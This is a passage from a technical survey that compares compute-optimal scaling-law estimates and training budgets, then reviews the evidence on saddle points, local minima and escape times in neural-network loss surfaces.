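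Limisiewicz and colleagues also found that the stable quantity is bytes per parameter. At 10²⁰ operations, the best ratio was about 60 bytes per parameter, or about 13 tokens with a common tokeniser that packs 4.57 bytes of English into each token. A tokeniser with longer tokens would need fewer tokens per parameter. Twenty tokens per parameter is a rule of thumb for particular data and tokenisers.

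| Estimate | a | Cost exponent | Compute for a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 1.37 | 23 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, three methods | 0.46 to 0.50 | 2.00 to 2.17 | 100 to 149 times |
| *Chinchilla Scaling*, refit | 0.51 | 1.96 | 91 times |
| Porian and colleagues, after tuning | 0.50 to 0.52 | 1.93 to 2.01 | 85 to 103 times |
| Liu and Gore, theory | 0.50 | 2.00 | 100 times |
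| Limisiewicz and colleagues | 0.525 | 1.90 | 80 times |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer runs | 0.57 | 1.75 | 57 times |
| Videau and colleagues, own runs | 0.46 | 2.16 | 144 times |
| Saunders and colleagues, both tables | 0.556 | 1.80 | 63 times |

Excluding the 2020 figure, the cost exponent is between about 1.75 and 2.2. If "cost" means the compute-optimal budget, Bengio was right that computation would grow much faster than linearly. But this growth follows from a formula in which every token is as useful to a large network as to a small one, so it doesn't support the reason he gave.

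It doesn't refute that reason either. If larger networks trained a little less efficiently, so that B grew as N^0.05, and α and β were one third, the cost exponent would rise from 2 to 2.15, which is well within the spread of the estimates.

### What developers actually train

Developers have seldom followed the compute-optimal rule. The table lists some well-known models, with compute calculated as 6 × active parameters × tokens. The last three are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

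| Model | Parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | all | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | all | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | all | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | all | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
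| Apertus 70B (2025) | 70 billion | all | 15 trillion | 210 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (2026) | 550 billion | 55 billion | 20 trillion | 360 | 6.6 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 32 trillion | 650 | 9.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Inkling (2026) | 975 billion | 41 billion | 45 trillion | 1,100 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |

Before 2022, most of the largest models used about 300 billion training tokens, regardless of their size. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model as large as GPT-3 should have used 3.7 trillion. Since then, the ratio of training tokens to parameters has risen above the level they estimated to be optimal.

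Within a family of models, training cost often grows almost linearly with size. The larger Llama model in the table has 51 times the parameters of the smaller one and took 53 times the compute, because Meta trained both on about the same amount of text. With quadratic growth, it would have taken about 2,600 times the compute. Compute should grow quadratically with model size if the only aim is the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute. Actual budgets also depend on how much text a developer has and how the model will be used after training.

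**Training past the optimum.** A small model is cheap to run, and *Agentic Large Language Models* gives this as the reason for ratios like that of Llama 3 8B. The algebra in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) makes it possible to estimate the price. Divide the best model size by √m and multiply its tokens by √m, so that compute stays the same. If α and β are equal, the excess loss rises by a factor of

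(m^(α/2) + m^(−α/2)) / 2

If both exponents are one third and the best ratio is 20 tokens per parameter, Llama 3 8B was trained at about 94 times the best ratio (m ≈ 94), and its excess loss is 30 percent above the lowest possible for its compute. A compute-optimal model with 35 billion parameters could then have reached the same loss with a fifth of the training compute.

But a model uses about 2N operations for every token it processes after training. The 8-billion-parameter model uses about 54 billion fewer operations per token than the 35-billion-parameter one, and after about 10 trillion tokens this saving offsets the extra computation from its longer training. A million users who each go through 30,000 tokens a day would reach that total in a year. Heavy "overtraining" is therefore sensible for a popular model, even though it looks wasteful by the compute-optimal standard.

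DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a mixture-of-experts model, has four times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B and was trained on twice as many tokens, but its training took a quarter of the compute because only some of its parameters are active on each token. It was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which is a standard compute-optimal ratio, or 650 per active parameter, which would make it heavily overtrained. The exponents in the earlier table come mostly from models that use every parameter on every token, so they would need to be refitted for mixture-of-experts models.

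**Limited data.** Hoffmann and colleagues project that a compute-optimal model with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens, nearly five times the largest figure in the table. A developer who runs out of new text can repeat the old, but their formula can't distinguish a repeated token from a new one. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, proposed one that can. With D for all the training tokens and U for the unique ones, the excess loss depends on

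h = p/N^α + q/D^β + r·N^γ/U^δ

through the factor h/(1 + h), which keeps the loss from rising above that of a model that has learned nothing. The first two terms are the familiar penalties for a small model and for short training. The third is a penalty for overfitting: it grows with the size of the model and shrinks only when there is more unique data. The formula predicted held-out losses better than its rivals in 16 of 18 tests.

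If U is fixed, the first and third terms change in opposite directions as the model grows, and beyond a certain size a larger model does worse however long it trains. In an experiment on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, that size was about 250,000 parameters. As model size approaches this limit, the budget for which that size is the best choice rises without bound, and no budget makes a larger model the best choice. A shortage of data would therefore make the compute-optimal cost rise faster with model size than any of the exponents above imply. Bryant and Liu also let the developer buy data, and as its price rises, the best plan shifts to smaller datasets and more passes through them.

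### From operations to money and time

The cost of a training run depends on how many chip-hours it takes, which in turn depends on utilisation, the share of their peak speed that the chips reach. Llama 3.1 405B took about 31 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100. Dividing its 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations by that time gives 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, roughly a third of the peak of 10¹⁵. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, the run cost $62 million, and it would have cost $21 million at full utilisation. If utilisation falls as developers spread a model over more chips, cost grows faster than the number of operations.

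Time depends more on the number of steps, because steps have to follow one another. Kaplan and colleagues found that the useful batch size grows about as C^0.24. Under their allocation this took care of nearly all the additional data, and the number of steps grew only as C^0.03. Under the quadratic rule, a model ten times larger takes ten times the tokens and a hundred times the compute. The useful batch is then about 3 times larger, which leaves 3.3 times as many steps. Even a developer with enough chips to keep each step as short as before would have to wait more than three times as long. (This combines a batch-size rule from 2020 with a later allocation rule, so the numbers are rough.)

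### A forecast that depended on the exponent

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published a forecast of when someone could afford to train a transformative AI system, meaning one with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Cotra's method, often called Bio Anchors, bases the model's size on the computation in a human brain, then calculates how much data a model of that size would need. Cotra estimated that data grows as N^0.8, where N is the model's size.

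Compute then grows as N^1.8. If data grows in proportion to N, as Hoffmann and colleagues found, compute grows as N². For a model 100,000 times larger than some reference model, the different exponents give:

| Rule | Cost exponent | Compute, relative to the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's compute-optimal division | 1.37 | 7 million times |
| Farseer runs | 1.75 | 0.6 billion times |
| Cotra's assumption | 1.8 | 1 billion times |
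| Tokens proportional to parameters | 2 | 10 billion times |

The linear data rule therefore makes the model ten times as expensive as Cotra assumed. If the compute that a developer can afford doubles every year, this delays the model by a little over three years. The effect on the whole forecast is smaller, because Cotra allowed for a wide range of exponents, including linear and faster-than-linear growth.

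The delay also comes from fixing the model's size in advance. The research behind the linear rule showed that a smaller model trained on more data can beat a larger one for the same compute, as Chinchilla beat Gopher with a quarter of the parameters. The same evidence would move the date earlier in a forecast that fixed performance and let size vary.

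## Whether training meets saddle points in real networks

The saddle-point view of 2014 is correct only if the loss surfaces of real networks have much the same critical points as random surfaces and training runs come close to the saddle points. These two claims need separate evidence.

### Linear networks

In a linear network, each hidden unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs unchanged. Such a network can compute only linear functions, but training it is not a convex problem, because its output depends on products of weights from different layers. In *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, Baldi and Hornik (1989) proved that, for a linear network with one hidden layer, every minimum of the squared error gives the same function and every other critical point is a saddle point.

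The easiest example to picture is an autoencoder, which is trained to reproduce its own inputs. With p hidden units, it can reproduce the data along at most p directions, and the loss is the total variance along the directions it leaves out. At the minimum, it reproduces the data along the p directions with the most variance, while at a saddle point it does so along a different set of directions or along fewer than p.

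*Numerically Recovering the Critical Points of a Deep Linear Autoencoder* (2019) used an example with 16 inputs, four hidden units and 128 weights. The variances of the data along the 16 directions were 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 16. There are 2,517 ways to pick four directions or fewer, so there are 2,517 kinds of critical point, and only one is the minimum. From Baldi and Hornik's description, one can work out how many directions curve downward at each:

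| Variances of the directions reproduced | Loss | Downward directions, out of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 136 | 64 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 126 | 48 |
| 16 | 120 | 45 |
| 16, 15 | 105 | 28 |
| 16, 15, 14 | 91 | 13 |
| 16, 15, 14, 12 | 79 | 1 |
| 16, 15, 14, 13 | 78 | 0 |

(Where the network reproduces fewer than four directions, the table assumes that the weights of its spare hidden units are zero.)

In the linear autoencoder, the index rises from 0 to one half as the loss increases. Among the critical points that use all four hidden units, each increase of 1 in the loss comes with exactly one more downward direction. Dauphin and colleagues found a similar rising curve in small nonlinear networks and took it as a sign that network losses resemble random surfaces, but the linear autoencoder has such a curve even though its loss surface is not random.

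Concern about saddle points also predates 2014. In *Linear Learning*, Baldi (1988) warned that their large number could cause problems for gradient descent, and that those with lower loss would be harder to leave because fewer directions lead downhill from them. The saddle point with a loss of 79 in the table has just one such direction. Baldi and Hornik nevertheless thought that training was unlikely to get stuck, partly because minibatch gradients are noisy.

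### Deeper and nonlinear networks

Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, extended the result to linear networks of any depth and any widths, under mild conditions on the data. Every local minimum is global, and every other critical point is a saddle point. According to *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), a deep linear network at a saddle point has likewise learned some components of the task but not others.

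Depth does add a complication. With one hidden layer, the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue at every saddle point. With two or more, there are saddle points where it has none. The simplest example has three weights:

f(w₁, w₂, w₃) = (1 − w₁w₂w₃)²

At the origin, every second derivative is zero. The loss falls if all three weights become slightly positive and rises if one of them becomes negative instead. This point has index 0, like a minimum, so a method that looks for negative curvature will find none there.

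Kawaguchi also stated the theorem for networks of rectifiers, but only under a strong assumption. In such a network, a signal travels from an input to the output along many paths, each passing through one unit per layer. A path is open only when all its units are switched on, which depends on the input and the weights. Kawaguchi assumed that every path is open with the same probability, regardless of the input and the weights, and considered the average output. Averaging replaces the on-off pattern with a constant, which makes the network linear. The theorem is correct, but it has very little bearing on networks whose units switch on and off.

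A year earlier, Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2015) had made this assumption and several others in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* to connect networks with random surfaces. They gave every path its own random input, although a real network sends the same inputs down all its paths. A network with 100 inputs, 500 hidden units and one output has 50,000 paths, so the model has 50,000 independent inputs where the network has 100. They also assumed that the network could work with far fewer distinct weights, spread evenly over its connections, and that the squares of the weights have a fixed sum.

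Under these assumptions, the loss has the same formula as the energy of a spherical spin glass, a physicist's model of a disordered magnet. Mathematicians had already worked out the critical points of this function, which is a Gaussian random surface. In a large network, almost every critical point above a certain loss is a saddle point with many downward directions. With three layers of weights, that threshold is −1.633 times a measure of the network's size, and the global minimum is about −1.657 times that measure. Nearly all the critical points with few downward directions therefore have a loss within 1.5 percent of the global minimum.

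This is the most exact form of the 2014 claim, but its assumptions are too strong. Kawaguchi pointed out that the training labels drop out of the final formula. The loss surface would be the same whether the labels were right, wrong or random, so it can't describe learning a particular task. Choromanska and colleagues called their assumptions "possibly unrealistic" and later posed removing them as an open problem.

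The experiments in "The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks" are more useful here than its theorem. The paper reports on 1,000 networks trained at each of five sizes, from 25 to 500 hidden units, on MNIST digits shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels. Final losses varied less from run to run in the larger networks. For some of the smaller sizes, the paper also reports the eigenvalues of the Hessian at the point where training ended. Only about 1 percent were negative, counting values below 0.001 in magnitude as zero. In a network with 25 hidden units and about 2,800 parameters, that is about 28 directions in which the loss curves downward.

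Pascanu and colleagues had reported fairly large negative curvature at the end of gradient descent on digits of the same size. The two findings are compatible, because even if only a few directions have negative curvature, it can be large in one of them. Choromanska and colleagues also lowered the learning rate during training, which Pascanu and colleagues may not have done. The 1,000 runs did not end at saddle points with many downward directions, where a stalled run would be under the 2014 view.

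### Poor local minima that researchers built

No theorem can rule out poor local minima for nonlinear networks in general, because researchers have constructed some. *Local minima in training of neural networks* (Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu, 2016) describes one for a network with two inputs, two sigmoid hidden units and nine parameters, on a dataset of ten points in two classes. All nine Hessian eigenvalues at the minimum are positive, from 0.0008 to 6.4. The network classifies four of the ten points correctly there, with an average loss of 0.578, while another setting of the weights gets eight right, with a loss of 0.382.

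This example was hard to find, and Świrszcz and colleagues wrote that their attempts to trap the network kept failing. They eventually ran gradient descent on the data points instead of the weights, moving the points until a chosen set of weights became a critical point. Starting from a random dataset almost always produced a saddle point instead of a minimum, which fits the idea that minima are rarer than saddle points.

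Points where training gets stuck are much easier to construct in networks with rectifiers. If the biases of one layer are so negative that none of its units switches on for any training example, the output is constant and small changes to the weights below have no effect, so the network is stuck however wide it is. *On the Omnipresence of Spurious Local Minima in Certain Neural Network Training* (2022) uses a related construction, in which every training input falls on a straight piece of each unit's activation function. The network then behaves like a linear model, and for almost any set of labels the best linear fit is a bad local minimum. *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* (2018) extends the theorem on linear networks to many other loss functions, but also shows that the theorem does not carry over to nonlinear networks, where even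 a slight nonlinearity can create bad local minima.

These results prove that such points exist, but a training run that starts from sensible weights may never come near one. Świrszcz and colleagues measured how often training succeeds on one task, a set of four points they called the flattened XOR. With rectifiers and gradient descent on all the data at once, 16 percent of runs succeeded with two hidden units, 66 percent with four and 86 percent with seven. Failures became rarer with width, which agrees with the view that larger networks are easier to train. Gradient descent with noisy gradients could solve the task with only two hidden units.

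### How widening a network turns one critical point into many

Networks have a source of saddle points that does not depend on random surfaces. In a network with one hidden layer, a hidden unit can be replaced by two copies with the same incoming weights. If the original's outgoing weight is v and the copies have outgoing weights λv and (1 − λ)v, the network computes the same function for every λ.

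If the original network was at a critical point, the wider one is too. The gradient on each copy's outgoing weight equals the original gradient, which is zero. The gradient on each copy's incoming weights is the original gradient multiplied by λ or 1 − λ, so it is also zero. Varying λ therefore turns one critical point into a line of them, all with the same loss. With k copies instead of two, they form a flat region with k − 1 dimensions.

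The wider network can also do something that the original couldn't, which is to move the copies apart. Shift the incoming weights of one copy by (1 − λ)u and those of the other by −λu, where u is any small change. To first order the effects on the output cancel, and the loss changes by about

½ λ(1 − λ) uᵀHu

H is the part of the Hessian that comes from the curvature of the unit's own response to its inputs. Ding, Li and Sun (2026), in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, call it the inner Hessian. They proved that when the original point is a local minimum with a loss above zero, the signs of its eigenvalues decide what the plateau consists of:

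| Eigenvalues of the inner Hessian | λ between 0 and 1 | λ below 0 or above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| all positive | minima | saddle points |
| all negative | saddle points | minima |
| some of each | saddle points | saddle points |

If the original point is a saddle point, the whole plateau consists of saddle points. The proofs cover networks with one hidden layer, one output, a smooth activation function and squared error.

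In every row, at least part of the plateau consists of saddle points. The plateau can contain minima only if all the eigenvalues, one for each of the unit's inputs, have the same sign. That seems unlikely for a unit with hundreds of inputs, although the theorem doesn't give the probability.

*Uncovering Critical Sets of Deep Neural Networks via Sample-Independent Critical Lifting* (Zhang, Zhang and Luo, 2025) builds on earlier work showing that a network's loss surface contains the critical points of all narrower networks. A network with 500 hidden units therefore has critical points where it acts like a network with 499 units, 10 units or one. Bengio described one such case in 2013, in which several units do the same thing and only slowly become different.

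Both sides can cite this result. Wider networks do have more saddle points, as the 2014 papers claimed, but some of those saddle points were local minima in a narrower network, and widening it added directions in which the loss decreases.

Widening doesn't remove every poor minimum. Petzka and Sminchisescu (2018), in *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks*, used unit splitting to show that some remain in sigmoid networks of any width. These minima are of a peculiar kind, though, which they illustrate with the function

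f(x, y) = x²(1 − y²)

Every point with x = 0 and y between −1 and 1 is a local minimum. The function is constant along this line, but beyond y = 1 it decreases on both sides of the line. Exact gradient descent would stop on the line, where the gradient is zero, but noise could move it along. Petzka and Sminchisescu proved that in networks with one layer at least as wide as the number of training examples, and no narrow bottleneck after it, every poor minimum has a similar path to lower loss, along which the loss never rises. They also found that splitting units in deeper layers rarely seems to produce minima and more often produces saddle points.

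### Searches that stop where nothing is critical

The 2014 papers relied on numerical searches for critical points, but Newton-type methods can stop at points that are not critical. These methods use the Hessian to estimate how the gradient will change, then compute a step that should bring it to zero. If the loss has no curvature along the gradient, the estimated change from moving in that direction is zero, so the method takes no step. *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses* (Frye, Simon and colleagues, 2020) calls such points gradient-flat.

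One of their examples, reduced to a single variable, is

f(x) = ¼x⁴ − 3x² + 9x

The only critical point is the minimum at x = −3. At x = √2 the curvature is zero and the slope is 3.3, a little less than at the points on either side. A search that minimizes the size of the slope can therefore settle there, but gradient descent would continue past it.

Frye and colleagues first tested their search for critical points on the linear autoencoder, whose critical points are known, and it found them. When they replaced the linear units with nonlinear ones and kept the same data, the search never converged as it should near a critical point.

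They then made 100 searches on a small autoencoder with two hidden layers, using MNIST digits shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels:

| Where the search ended | Share of searches |
|---|---|
| Probably at a critical point | 14% |
| In a gradient-flat region | 28% |
| Neither | 58% |

In 89 of the 100 searches, the method passed through at least one point where the gradient lay almost entirely in directions without curvature.

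When Frye and colleagues plotted index against loss for the most gradient-flat point of each search, they got the same kind of rising curve as the 2014 papers, even though most of the points weren't critical. The few that probably were critical did not lie along the curve, and all had a low index and the same loss as a network with every weight at zero. Stopping a search too early can also distort the curve. When Frye and colleagues cut searches short on the linear autoencoder, the resulting points were far from the true relationship between index and loss.

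This badly weakens the most direct evidence from 2014. Dauphin and colleagues did not report how small the gradient had to be for a point to count as critical. Frye and colleagues noticed that one of the 2014 saddle-free Newton runs seemed to end with a gradient of about 1, only a tenth of its size during training. The 2014 paper left out too many details for them to repeat its searches exactly, so they argue partly by analogy. But a rising curve now has at least three possible sources: a random surface, a linear network, and a set of points that aren't critical.

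Some of the 2014 evidence still holds. The number of negative eigenvalues describes the curvature at a point whether or not the gradient there is zero, so the searches still suggest that regions of high loss curve downward in more directions. The comparisons between optimisers don't depend on finding critical points either. But it no longer follows that a saddle point was holding training back in those regions. A stalled run might instead have been on a long, gentle slope, where the remedy is larger steps rather than a method for escaping saddle points.

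(Frye and colleagues' networks were very small too. They expect gradient-flat regions to be more common in larger networks, whose Hessians have more eigenvalues near zero.)

### What lies on the way from start to solution

Another approach is to leave critical points aside and look at the ground that training covers. Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2015), in *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems*, took a network's random starting weights and its final weights and computed the loss at points on the straight line between them:

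θ = (1 − α) θ_start + α θ_end

They did this for seven models, including image classifiers with several kinds of unit, a recurrent network that models text, and a linear network. In most models, the loss fell smoothly from one end of the line to the other, apart from a flat stretch near the start. They repeated the test on one network with 200 points on the line, then zoomed in on both ends, and found no small bumps.

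There were a few exceptions. For a convolutional network, the line crossed a low barrier close to the starting weights. For a generative model of digits, the line passed through a local minimum with a high loss, but the training run had stayed far from it. When Goodfellow and colleagues looked at the region between the line and the path of training, they found that one network's path had followed a narrow ravine with steep sides.

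They saw negative curvature early in most runs and attributed it to a saddle point near the origin, where all the weights are zero. Training left it without apparent difficulty. They found no evidence that a saddle point or a local minimum had slowed any run, and suspected poor conditioning and noisy gradients instead. In their best image classifier, most of the learning happened in the first few epochs, and the run spent most of its time on the flat floor of a valley. In the 2014 account, training stalls while the loss is still high, but these runs slowed down after the loss was already low.

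The straight-line test misses a lot, however. Above all, it measures distance and not time. Goodfellow and colleagues' simplest model has two weights:

f(w₁, w₂) = (1 − w₁w₂)²

The loss (1 − w₁w₂)² has a saddle point at the origin and a minimum at w₁ = w₂ = 1. If both weights start at 0.01 and the learning rate is 0.01, gradient descent takes about 290 steps to bring the loss below 0.01. About 40 percent of those steps are on the first tenth of the straight line from the starting point to the minimum. If both weights start at 0.0001, it takes about 520 steps, and two thirds of them are on the first tenth. Plots of the loss along the line look almost identical in the two cases. A saddle point near the start could therefore take up most of a training run but appear on such a plot only as a short flat stretch.

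The test also can't show what kind of point training ended at. The loss could slope smoothly down the line to a saddle point, and Goodfellow and colleagues allowed that some of their solutions might be saddle points. Nor did training follow the line exactly. In one network the line accounted for at least two thirds of the length of the weight vector throughout training, but training could still have met obstacles off the line. Each training step uses the loss on a small batch of examples, which can have obstacles that the total loss doesn't.

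The choice of models also matters, because all seven performed well on standard benchmarks, with settings that mostly came from earlier papers. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that training might never meet serious obstacles, or might work well only when it doesn't meet them. A network that stalled badly, such as Dauphin and colleagues' recurrent network, would not have been in the sample.

### Curvature during training

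Researchers who measure the Hessian of trained networks usually find that most of its eigenvalues are close to zero. Choromanska and colleagues reported this for large networks, and Frye and colleagues treat it as typical. The textbook saddle point, which curves clearly up or down in every direction, is therefore a poor guide to real loss surfaces. The condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, is also hard to interpret. It is enormous when the smallest curvature is practically zero, but the flattest directions matter only if moving along them would eventually reduce the loss.

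The largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, is better understood. In a bowl, gradient descent with learning rate η diverges once the sharpness exceeds 2/η. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen et al., 2021) found that in networks trained with full gradients, the sharpness rose to about 2/η and then hovered there. The loss went up and down over short periods but kept falling over longer ones.

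With a learning rate of 0.01, for example, the sharpness climbs to about 200, and with 0.005 it can climb to about 400. So the steepest curvature a network meets depends on how people train it as well as on its size. This complicates Bengio's conjecture, in which the condition number grows with the network. Slow progress could also have a cause other than saddle points, since the steepest direction repeatedly limits training. The pattern is less clear with small batches.

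Measuring even the sharpness of a large language model directly takes too much computation, according to *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes a substitute called critical sharpness, which needs fewer than ten forward passes once the direction of the next update is known. So few are enough because the loss at several points along a line reveals the curvature along that line. This makes it practical to follow the steep directions that limit the learning rate in a large model. But the gradient is often still tiny along the direction that leads out of a saddle point, so an update hardly moves that way, and a measurement along the update could easily miss that direction.

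## How long saddle points delay training, and whether the delay grows with size

The effect of saddle points on training compute depends on how long they delay a run and whether that delay grows with model size N. A delay of fifty steps hardly matters, but a delay of a million steps could use up the whole budget.

### The escape time

Suppose the loss has curvature −λ along one direction, and let y be the distance from the saddle point along it. The gradient in that direction is −λy, so each step of gradient descent multiplies y by 1 + ηλ. A run that starts at an offset y₀ reaches a distance δ after

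steps = ln(δ/y₀) / ln(1 + ηλ)

With a learning rate of 0.1, the offset takes about 145 steps to grow a millionfold if λ = 1, and 13,800 steps if λ = 0.01. Starting a thousand times closer to the saddle point would add only 72 steps to the 145, so flatness delays training much more than closeness does.

The number of parameters affects the starting offset. Suppose a run sits exactly at the saddle point and gets a nudge of length r in a random direction. The nudge has N components whose squares add up to r², so a typical component is about r/√N, and only the one along the escape direction helps. This adds ½ ln N to the numerator. If r is a millionth of δ, the waits are:

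| Parameters | Steps if λ = 1 | Steps if λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 145 | 13,800 |
| 1 million | 217 | 20,700 |
| 1 billion | 254 | 24,200 |
| 1 trillion | 290 | 27,600 |

Increasing the number of parameters, N, from a million to a trillion lengthens the delay by a third, which is roughly how much N^0.02 grows over that range. This is the worst case, in which only one direction leads down. If a tenth of all directions lead down, about a third of the nudge's length lies in those directions, regardless of N.

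Size could matter more through the curvatures. The steepest upward curvature, ℓ, caps the learning rate. With η = 1/ℓ and a small λ, the wait is roughly

(ℓ/λ) × ln(δ/y₀)

The ratio ℓ/λ affects training time near a saddle point as the condition number does in a bowl. If the ratio rose with N, saddle points would delay larger networks more. Saddle-free Newton removes the dependence on this ratio by dividing by the curvature.

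On Bray and Dean's random surface, the model behind the 2014 argument, the ratio depends on how far down the saddle point lies and not on N. The curvatures form a semicircle, whose two edges give the steepest ways up and down. For an offset that has to grow a millionfold, the escape times are:

| h (0 at average height, 1 at the threshold for minima) | Index | Steps to escape |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20 |
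| 0.5 | 20% | 48 |
| 0.9 | 2% | 269 |
| 0.99 | 0.06% | 2,756 |

So the saddle points with the highest loss are the quickest to leave. Dauphin and colleagues attributed plateaus to the many nearly flat directions at such points, but a training run leaves along the steepest way down, regardless of the number of flat directions. Leaving may take longer in real networks, because their curvatures cluster near zero instead of forming a semicircle, which could make ℓ/λ much larger.

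### What the theorems guarantee

Most theorems about escaping saddle points cover only strict ones, which have at least one direction of negative curvature. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016) shows that gradient descent with a random start and a small enough constant learning rate reaches a local minimum with probability 1, unless the loss falls without limit. The result assumes that the loss is twice continuously differentiable and that every critical point is either a local minimum or a strict saddle point.

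In the earlier example, 5x² − y², gradient descent gets trapped only if y starts at exactly zero, which has probability zero with a random start. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) extends the result to critical points that aren't isolated. That extension is needed for neural networks because splitting a hidden unit turns one critical point into a line of them. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) extends the result to several other optimisers, including mirror descent and block coordinate descent.

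These theorems put no limit on the number of steps, but *Escaping From Saddle Points* (2015) proves one for gradient descent with added noise. The number of steps needed to get close to a local minimum grows at most as a power of N, the number of parameters. That power is at least 4, which for a billion parameters means a factor of at least 10³⁶, so the limit is too loose for us to learn almost anything about real training from it.

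Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, brought the limit down to powers of log N. Their method is ordinary gradient descent, except that when the gradient becomes very small and there has been no recent nudge, it moves the parameters a short distance in a random direction. They assumed that the curvature never exceeds ℓ and that the Hessian changes at a bounded rate, ρ. With high probability, the method then finds a point where the gradient is at most ε and no curvature is below −√(ρε), and the number of steps is at most a constant times

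ℓ(L₀ − L*)/ε² × log⁴(N × other terms)

L₀ is the starting loss and L* is the lowest possible loss. Without the logarithm, this is the classic limit for finding any point with a small gradient, including saddle points. Avoiding the strict saddle points adds only the logarithmic factor.

The proof depends on the shape of the region around a saddle point where gradient descent is slow to escape. In three dimensions, this region looks like a thin, bent pancake. Treating it as a flat disc would bring powers of N back into the limit. Jin and colleagues showed that if two starting points differ along the escape direction by more than a small fraction of r/√N, at least one of them escapes quickly. The region can't be thicker than that, so a random nudge is unlikely to land in it.

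The fourth power of a logarithm can grow up to fivefold from a million parameters to a billion, whereas the simple calculation above gives a 17 percent longer wait. Jin and colleagues suspected that at least one factor of log N is unavoidable.

A bigger gap in the argument is that ℓ, ρ and the starting loss may depend on N. In the simplified sigmoid network discussed earlier, the steepest curvature rises in proportion to the number of hidden units, and so does the limit on the number of steps if ℓ is set to that curvature. The theorem rules out a large delay from the number of dimensions alone, but it doesn't settle Bengio's original worry, which was about curvature.

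Training on minibatches brings in another condition. Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues (2019), in *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning*, kept the dependence on N logarithmic for minibatch gradients that change smoothly with the parameters. Without that smoothness, their limit contains an extra factor of N. If real runs were as slow as this limit allows, compute would grow as N². But it is only an upper limit, and earlier analyses of the same case had a factor of at least N⁴. (Networks of rectifiers don't fit either version exactly, since their gradients jump when a unit switches on or off.)

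Their method also adds its own random noise, whereas the natural noise of minibatches may be weak in the direction that leads out of the saddle point. Jin and colleagues describe an analysis by Daneshmand and colleagues that relies on the noise along this escape direction. If only a 1/N share of the noise variance lies along it, the limit again grows as N⁴.

### Without noise, the waits can compound

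In *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, Du, Lee and colleagues (2017) constructed a smooth function of N parameters on which exact gradient descent passes N saddle points one after another. The time this takes grows exponentially with N, even from an ordinary random starting point.

The delay compounds because a run escapes each saddle point along a different coordinate. While the run is near one saddle point, the coordinates it will need later shrink towards zero. If they shrink as fast as the current escape coordinate grows, each delay is twice as long as the one before. At that rate, if the first delay lasts 10 steps, the twentieth lasts about 5 million.

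Random nudges stop this by keeping every coordinate from getting too close to zero. Du and colleagues proved that gradient descent with occasional nudges spends about the same time at each saddle point and reaches a minimum in a number of steps that grows only as a power of N.

Zuo (2020), in *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time*, found exponentially long delays with only two parameters, so such delays don't require many parameters. They occur when training follows the exact gradient into a very narrow band around the saddle point, which minibatch training is much less likely to do.

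### Hidden units that start out alike

In the plateau that Saad and Solla studied, the network's hidden units are nearly alike, and the network leaves along a direction of negative curvature. The escape-time formula therefore applies, and the time on the plateau depends on the logarithm of how different the units were at the start.

Maleknia and Sato (2026), in *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, examined a network with just two hidden units:

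f(x) = v₁ tanh(w₁x) + v₂ tanh(w₂x)

Two units that start with exactly the same weights stay identical throughout training. Random initialization avoids this with probability 1, but training can still spend a long time near the region where one unit could replace both.

A two-unit model can't show how the delay depends on width. A wider layer has more pairs of nearly identical units, but not every pair has to separate, because redundant copies don't increase the loss. In Livni and colleagues' experiment, extra units reduced the number of iterations. The data may matter more than size, since earlier work cited in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) found that the length of such plateaus can depend strongly on how the inputs vary together.

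### Saddle points without negative curvature

Deeper networks have saddle points that aren't strict, and the guarantees don't apply to those. For example, f(x) = x³ has zero slope and zero curvature at x = 0. Gradient descent from any small positive x slows as it approaches zero and never gets past it, although the loss is lower on the other side. A random start can therefore have a real chance of getting stuck.

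Nudges don't guarantee that training reaches a minimum either. Jin and colleagues guarantee only a point with a small gradient and no strongly negative curvature. The origin of the earlier example, (1 − w₁w₂w₃)², fits that description, so a method could stop there and still satisfy the theorem, even though the loss there is 1 and the minimum is 0.

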